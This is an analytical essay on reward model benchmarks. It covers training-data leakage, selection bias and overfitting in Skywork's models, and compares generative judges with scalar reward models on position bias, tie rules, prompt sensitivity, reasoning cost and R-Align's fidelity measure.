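Overlap checks take little compute and catch straightforward copying. For Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. The team then searched the prompts and both responses for runs as short as five words, had a language model review the matches, and found no further contamination. Skywork had not released the data when Zhilin Wang wrote about it in July 2025, so nobody outside the company could repeat the check.

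Wang argues that this secrecy creates a bad incentive. Lambert added a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork set, and developers can avoid the risk of being flagged by hiding their training data. Wang proposes that leaderboards label every model by how much its developer has disclosed, so that readers can treat high scores from secret data with more caution.

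Unseen prompts, like most of those in RewardBench 2, prevent earlier exposure, but they stay unseen only until the benchmark is released. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) works around this by using only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. This limits what the base model can have learned from them, but it also rules out comparisons with older models on most established benchmarks.

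Wang also recommends hidden test sets, which prevent developers from training on the items but not from selecting models by score. A developer who can submit twenty versions and see their scores gets the same two-point advantage as before, so the operator also has to limit submissions. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the operator has to send that developer the hidden prompts. Outsiders can't check a hidden set for wrong labels the way Land and Bikel checked public ones.

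Frick and colleagues, who built PPE, planned instead to replace its data with new votes from Chatbot Arena, which they can collect at any time. They say this would largely remove the effect of earlier leaks. New votes would also reflect newer language models and changes in what people prefer. But scores from different editions would not be directly comparable unless someone retested the older reward models. The plan also covers only the human votes, not the correctness set, which uses public tests whose answers may already be in a base model's training data.

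### Better model or better fit?

Choosing data by benchmark score can improve a reward model. Developers need some measure of progress, and a preference dataset that teaches a reward model to spot factual errors should raise its score by making it better at that task. In the twenty-model example, suppose the models' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The winner will then appear to be about 2.9 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. The developer has therefore chosen a better model than average, although its published score is too high.

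Skywork's second generation gives this argument some support. Before RewardBench 2 existed, Liu and colleagues tracked progress on six other benchmarks in an early experiment on their new data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B later led the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published, ahead of much larger models. RewardBench 2 is made mostly of unseen prompts, so fitting the older benchmarks can't easily explain this result unless the benchmarks share peculiarities. This wasn't a blind test, though, because RewardBench 2 was already public when Skywork released the model.

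There is more reason to doubt an experimental version of the same model. Skywork trained it on the original 26 million pairs plus pairs that its filters had rejected, with the labels of the rejected pairs swapped. Wang found a way to test it without seeing the training data. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions that tell the model answering them to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still stated its answer, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

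| Skywork reward model | Original questions | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, experimental version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 80K version 0.1, Llama 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 80K version 0.2, Llama 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental version lost its lead over the standard one. Wang takes this as a sign of overfitting to JudgeBench's question format, but not as proof of training on the benchmark. All five models lost some accuracy, so the letters may simply have made the answers easier to find before they were deleted. The difference between drops of 13.6 and 4.6 points is also only 14 questions.

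Agreement with wrong labels is another clue to leakage, because a reward model with better judgement should disagree with them more often. The experimental version scored 97.8 on RewardBench and 96.0 on RM-Bench. If every label that Land and Bikel flagged were wrong, a perfect judge would score lower, at 94.6 and 91.4. But some of the flagged labels may be correct, so people would have to check them before treating these scores as evidence of leakage.

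Testing reward models on new questions built in the same way would expose memorised items and lucky selection, but not a fit to the builders' preferences. The safety and ethics tests by Ghazaryan and Dönmez are a stronger check because their pairs come from other datasets. RewardBench scores predicted accuracy on these tests well, which suggests that the scores reflect more than leakage. But the sample ranged from very weak models to leaderboard leaders, so the result is weak evidence about differences near the top.

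The most direct evidence would come from training two reward models from the same base model, one on a preference dataset selected by benchmark score and the other on a dataset of the same size selected without the benchmark. If the reward model with the higher score also produces better policies, as judged by people or by tests not used in the selection, the improvement is real. If the policies are equally good, the extra points came from fitting the benchmark.

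## Can generative judges and scalar reward models share one ranking?

Even a benchmark with no leakage compares systems that work in different ways. Six of the top 21 entries in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results are generative judges, and most of the others are scalar reward models. A scalar model's score depends on the model and the test items, while a judge's score also depends on its instructions, the form of the question and how much it writes before answering.

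### How each kind reaches a decision

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. It can rank 16 answers in 16 passes, and the ranking is always consistent.

A model trained with DPO also gives each answer its own score, which Lambert and colleagues write as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

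The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The comparison then depends on how much more probable training made each answer. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raised the log probability of one answer from −120 to −100 and that of another from −80 to −75. The first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5, even though the model is still far more likely to write the second.

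A generative judge usually reads both answers together, writes an analysis and ends with "A" or "B". This verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes using the log probability that the judge gives to the token "A" as a numerical score. A probability of 90% then indicates a stronger preference for A than a probability of 55%.

Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 verdicts, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Frick and colleagues gave judges a separate set of pairs in PPE because judges can't easily compare 32 answers at once.

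In RewardBench 2, judges pick the best of four answers or rate each one from 1 to 10. The ratings resemble scalar scores but can take only ten values.

### Order, ties and the number of answers

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 20% of pairs regardless of content and is right 90% of the time on the rest. It scores 92% if the benchmark always puts the chosen response first, 72% if it always puts it second, and 82% if the order is random. If the judge gets credit only for being right in both orders, it scores 72%.

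The last rule is reasonable, but it makes a judge's score hard to compare with a scalar model's. Random guessing would score 25% for a judge but 50% for a scalar model. A difference like this may explain why J1-Llama-8B, a judge trained to reason, scores only 42.0 on JudgeBench in the table Wu and colleagues compiled.

Ties are a problem mainly when judges rate answers. Take the RewardBench 2 question about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer, "acute scalene", an 8 and gives the three wrong answers 8, 5 and 3. The correct answer ties for first with one wrong answer, so the judge earns half a point. If the judge had to pick one of the four, it would earn either one point or nothing. A scalar model that scored the top two answers 2.31 and 2.30 would also earn one point or nothing, depending on whether the correct answer got the higher score.

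RewardBench 2 gives a judge half a point when it ties the correct answer with one wrong answer for the top rating. This is fair because breaking the tie at random would earn the same on average. Other rules would give very different scores. If a judge rates the correct answer highest on 60% of items and ties it for the top rating with one wrong answer on another 30%, it scores 75% under the RewardBench 2 rule. It would score 60% if ties counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right.

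Malik and colleagues tested each judge with two prompt formats and reported the better result, because nobody had settled how best to prompt a judge. Scalar models had only one result each. If the two formats were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.1 points, taking the higher score would add about 0.6 points on average (own calculation). The published table doesn't record which format produced each judge's score. On safety, judges may instead be at a disadvantage, because companies' content filters may have blocked some requests before the judge could answer.

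The number of answers per question matters much more. *R-Align* splits each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs, while Yue and colleagues have the judge choose among all four answers. Both leave out the ties domain.

| Judge | Choosing among four | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 82.7 |
| RRM-32B | 60.2 | 88.5 |

Someone who took one score from each paper could conclude that Qwen3-8B beats RRM-32B by more than 20 points, although Qwen3-8B scores lower in both formats.

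Missing sections cause a similar problem. The two Prometheus judges have no score on RewardBench's older test sets. The smaller one, Prometheus-7b-v2.0, ranks just above starchat2-15b, but would trail it by 72.4 to 74.2 if only the four sections they share were counted (own calculation). Judges can be scored on the older sets, as Lambert and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B Instruct as a judge and it scored 70.4 there.

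### The same judge with different instructions

Frick and colleagues tested several judges with two prompts, one from the chatbot test Arena-Hard and one from AlpacaEval. The table shows accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs and on its human votes.

| Judge | Correctness, Arena-Hard prompt | Correctness, AlpacaEval prompt | Votes, Arena-Hard prompt | Votes, AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
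| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 59 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 56 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63 | 59 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

Claude did better on correctness than eight of the nine main reward models in the same table when given the Arena-Hard prompt, but worse than eight of them when given the AlpacaEval prompt. The gap between prompts was largest in mathematics, where Claude's accuracy was 86% with one prompt and 63% with the other.

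No prompt was best for every judge and task. Llama did better on correctness with the Arena-Hard prompt but better on human votes with the AlpacaEval prompt. A leaderboard that gives every judge the same prompt may therefore favour some of them.

More elaborate instructions can also lower a judge's score. When Yue and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write criteria for each question before judging, its RewardBench 2 score fell from 57.0 to 50.6. The model wrote the criteria without seeing the answers, so the criteria often missed the important difference between them or imposed requirements that didn't fit. With the guides written from labelled examples, the same model scored 70.5, a difference of about 20 points with no change to its weights.

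### Does more reasoning make a better judge?

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that can give its verdict either as the first token or after writing out its reasoning. In a mixed mode, it writes out its reasoning only when the first-token verdict is uncertain. The table also includes a scalar model built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B.

| System | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Seconds per decision |
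|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, quick verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 0.12 |
| Judge, with reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 26.1 |
| Judge, mixed | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | Not given |

Reasoning improved the judge on all three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, it corrected the quick verdict in 25.7% of cases but made a right verdict wrong in 18.1%. The scalar model still did slightly better than the reasoning judge on two of the three benchmarks. However, Skywork trained it on about 26 million preference pairs, while Wu and colleagues used only 20,000 examples.

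They also observe that scalar models tend to do better on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and judges on its hard ones, and conclude that judges are better at complex cases. But a comparison is "easy" in RM-Bench when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so scalar models could get the same results by favouring elaborate answers.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reason Only When Needed* that their 7B reasoning model and the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B both average 70.1 on RM-Bench. The scalar model scores 89.0 on easy comparisons and 46.6 on hard ones, while the reasoning model scores 79.5 and 59.5. A table that shows only the average would hide this difference and make the two models look interchangeable.

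Another way to use more compute is to ask the judge repeatedly and take a majority vote. If each verdict were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, a vote of 15 would be right about 95% of the time. But voting reduces only random errors, and a judge that consistently prefers bullet points will make the same mistake in most of its votes.

*ReflectRM* (2026) compares two ways of using 15 judge calls. One takes 15 votes, while the other produces eight analyses and then makes seven comparisons between them to find the soundest. The second approach averaged 76.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for voting. The test matched the number of calls, though not necessarily the amount of text, and included no scalar model.

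### R-Align: right verdict, wrong reason

A judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and gives advice in bullet points, and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the first reply because of its bullet points is still scored as correct. A policy trained with that judge may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

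In one experiment, two judges had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reviews, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1 and RRM-32B scored 74.7. Each judge then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

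To look for the cause, they checked the judges' reasons against reference explanations, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote from the correct label or, for HelpSteer3, from the reviewers' comments. For each correct verdict, Gemini then identified the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge had named them. A vague reason such as "more detailed" failed if the reference pointed to a specific error.

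The resulting fidelity score counts an item only if both the verdict and the reason are right:

$$\text{fidelity}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason})$$

On HelpSteer3, 74.7% of RRM-32B's verdicts were correct, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts had a wrong reason. Its fidelity, the share of all verdicts that were correct and had a right reason, was therefore 30.6%. For Qwen3-14B, 40.0% of correct verdicts had a wrong reason, and fidelity was 44.5%. Across all the judges used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.366 with the policy's average result, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.947.

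Those correlations rest on seven judges. The published results for six of them make it possible to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B (own calculations).

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

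Without that one judge, accuracy predicts the results much better, and on HelpSteer3 its correlation is close to fidelity's. Six results are too few to establish that either measure is better. RRM-32B's failure still matters because accuracy did not predict it.

The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, because they proposed the measure and trained four of the seven judges, two of them to give reasons that match the references. The policies trained with those two performed best. In the clearest comparison, two 8B judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 72.9 and 73.1. The second had learned to match the reference reasons, and the policy trained with it averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained with the first.

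In one exception, training Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, but the resulting policy had a slightly higher average score (59.4 instead of 59.1).

Another weakness is that Gemini wrote the references and checked the reasons, and also achieved the highest fidelity on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. People checked only 53 of its decisions, all on one judge's reasons, though they mostly agreed with it. The method also assumes that a judge's written reason is what led to its verdict, which may not be true. And it can't test scalar models, since they give no reasons, so a leaderboard that mixes both kinds of model couldn't report fidelity for every entry.

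### What a decision costs

Estimates of the difference in computation vary widely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites one comparison in which a scalar model took 18.7 seconds per thousand samples and a generative one took 92.5 seconds, about five times as long. In another comparison, a judge used one output token to give a verdict without reasoning and about 900 with it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, reasoning made the same judge more than 200 times slower.

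These differences matter most in training. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured, a million quick verdicts would take about 33 hours on one GPU, and a million with reasoning would take about 300 days. Processing many answers at once would shorten both times, but reasoning would still take a lot of GPU time.

A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same resources, but the 2026 studies discussed here don't do this, and it isn't obvious which resource to equalise. A model's arithmetic is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it reads and writes. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each of two answers has 450. A scalar model with 70 billion parameters reads 1,100 tokens, because it reads the prompt again with each answer. A judge with 8 billion parameters reads 1,000 and writes 900. The scalar model does about five times as much arithmetic,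 but it may well finish first, because a model can read tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time.

To turn pairwise verdicts into numerical rewards for training, *R-Align* had the judge compare each of the policy's answers with a stored answer from another model. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or for an answer that was much too long. If the policy wins with probability p, the variance of this reward is 4p(1 − p). The variance is 1 when the policy wins half the time but only 0.19 when it wins 95% of the time, so the signal weakens as the policy overtakes the stored answers. Wang and colleagues' method, *RRC*, instead builds rewards from a judge's rankings, using several comparison answers called anchors. It gave better results with more anchors and with more compute for the judge.

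There is little direct evidence on whether generative judges or scalar reward models train better policies. *SHE* (2025) tried both in the same pipeline, which trained a model to judge the relevance of online shopping results. The scalar model raised the final score from 77.04 to 77.31, and the generative one raised it to 77.66. With about 13,000 test samples, the difference of 0.35 points could be due to chance, and the task is much narrower than general chat.

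Developers can also combine the two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* suggests using a scalar model to filter most candidates and a judge for the uncertain or important ones. The time saved depends on how many cases are easy. Xue and colleagues found that about 58% of benchmark items needed no long reasoning, because repeated quick attempts mostly agreed. Wu and colleagues' mixed mode skipped reasoning in only 39% of cases and cut the average time by 27%, but by less than 10% on JudgeBench.

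### One table or two?

The case for a shared table is that developers choose between the two kinds of system. Either can be used for best-of-n sampling or to label pairs for DPO, and separate tables would hide useful comparisons. In the RewardBench 2 results, for instance, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points.

The boundary between generative judges and scalar reward models is also unclear. Wu and colleagues' judge works much like a scalar model when it answers with one token, and like a generative judge when it generates reasoning. Xue and colleagues list models trained with DPO as generative, although these models write no verdict and RewardBench scores them from token probabilities.

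The case for separate tables is that the same rank can mean different things. A scalar model's entry describes a model that developers can download and use as tested, while a judge's entry also depends on the prompt, the question format and the amount of computation allowed. Changing any of these can move the judge's score by more than the gap between neighbouring entries.

Judges take the top five places for accuracy on PPE's human votes, but the nine systems Frick and colleagues tested in training were all dedicated reward models. The correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and training results is therefore not direct evidence about those judges.

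A shared table is defensible for accuracy alone, if every system is tested on the same pairs, must choose one response from each, and is scored under the same rules for ties and response order. The table shouldn't rank systems by their expected value in training. Each judge's entry also needs its prompt, number of calls, tokens generated and time per decision. PPE's tables already do part of this by listing Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, once for each prompt.
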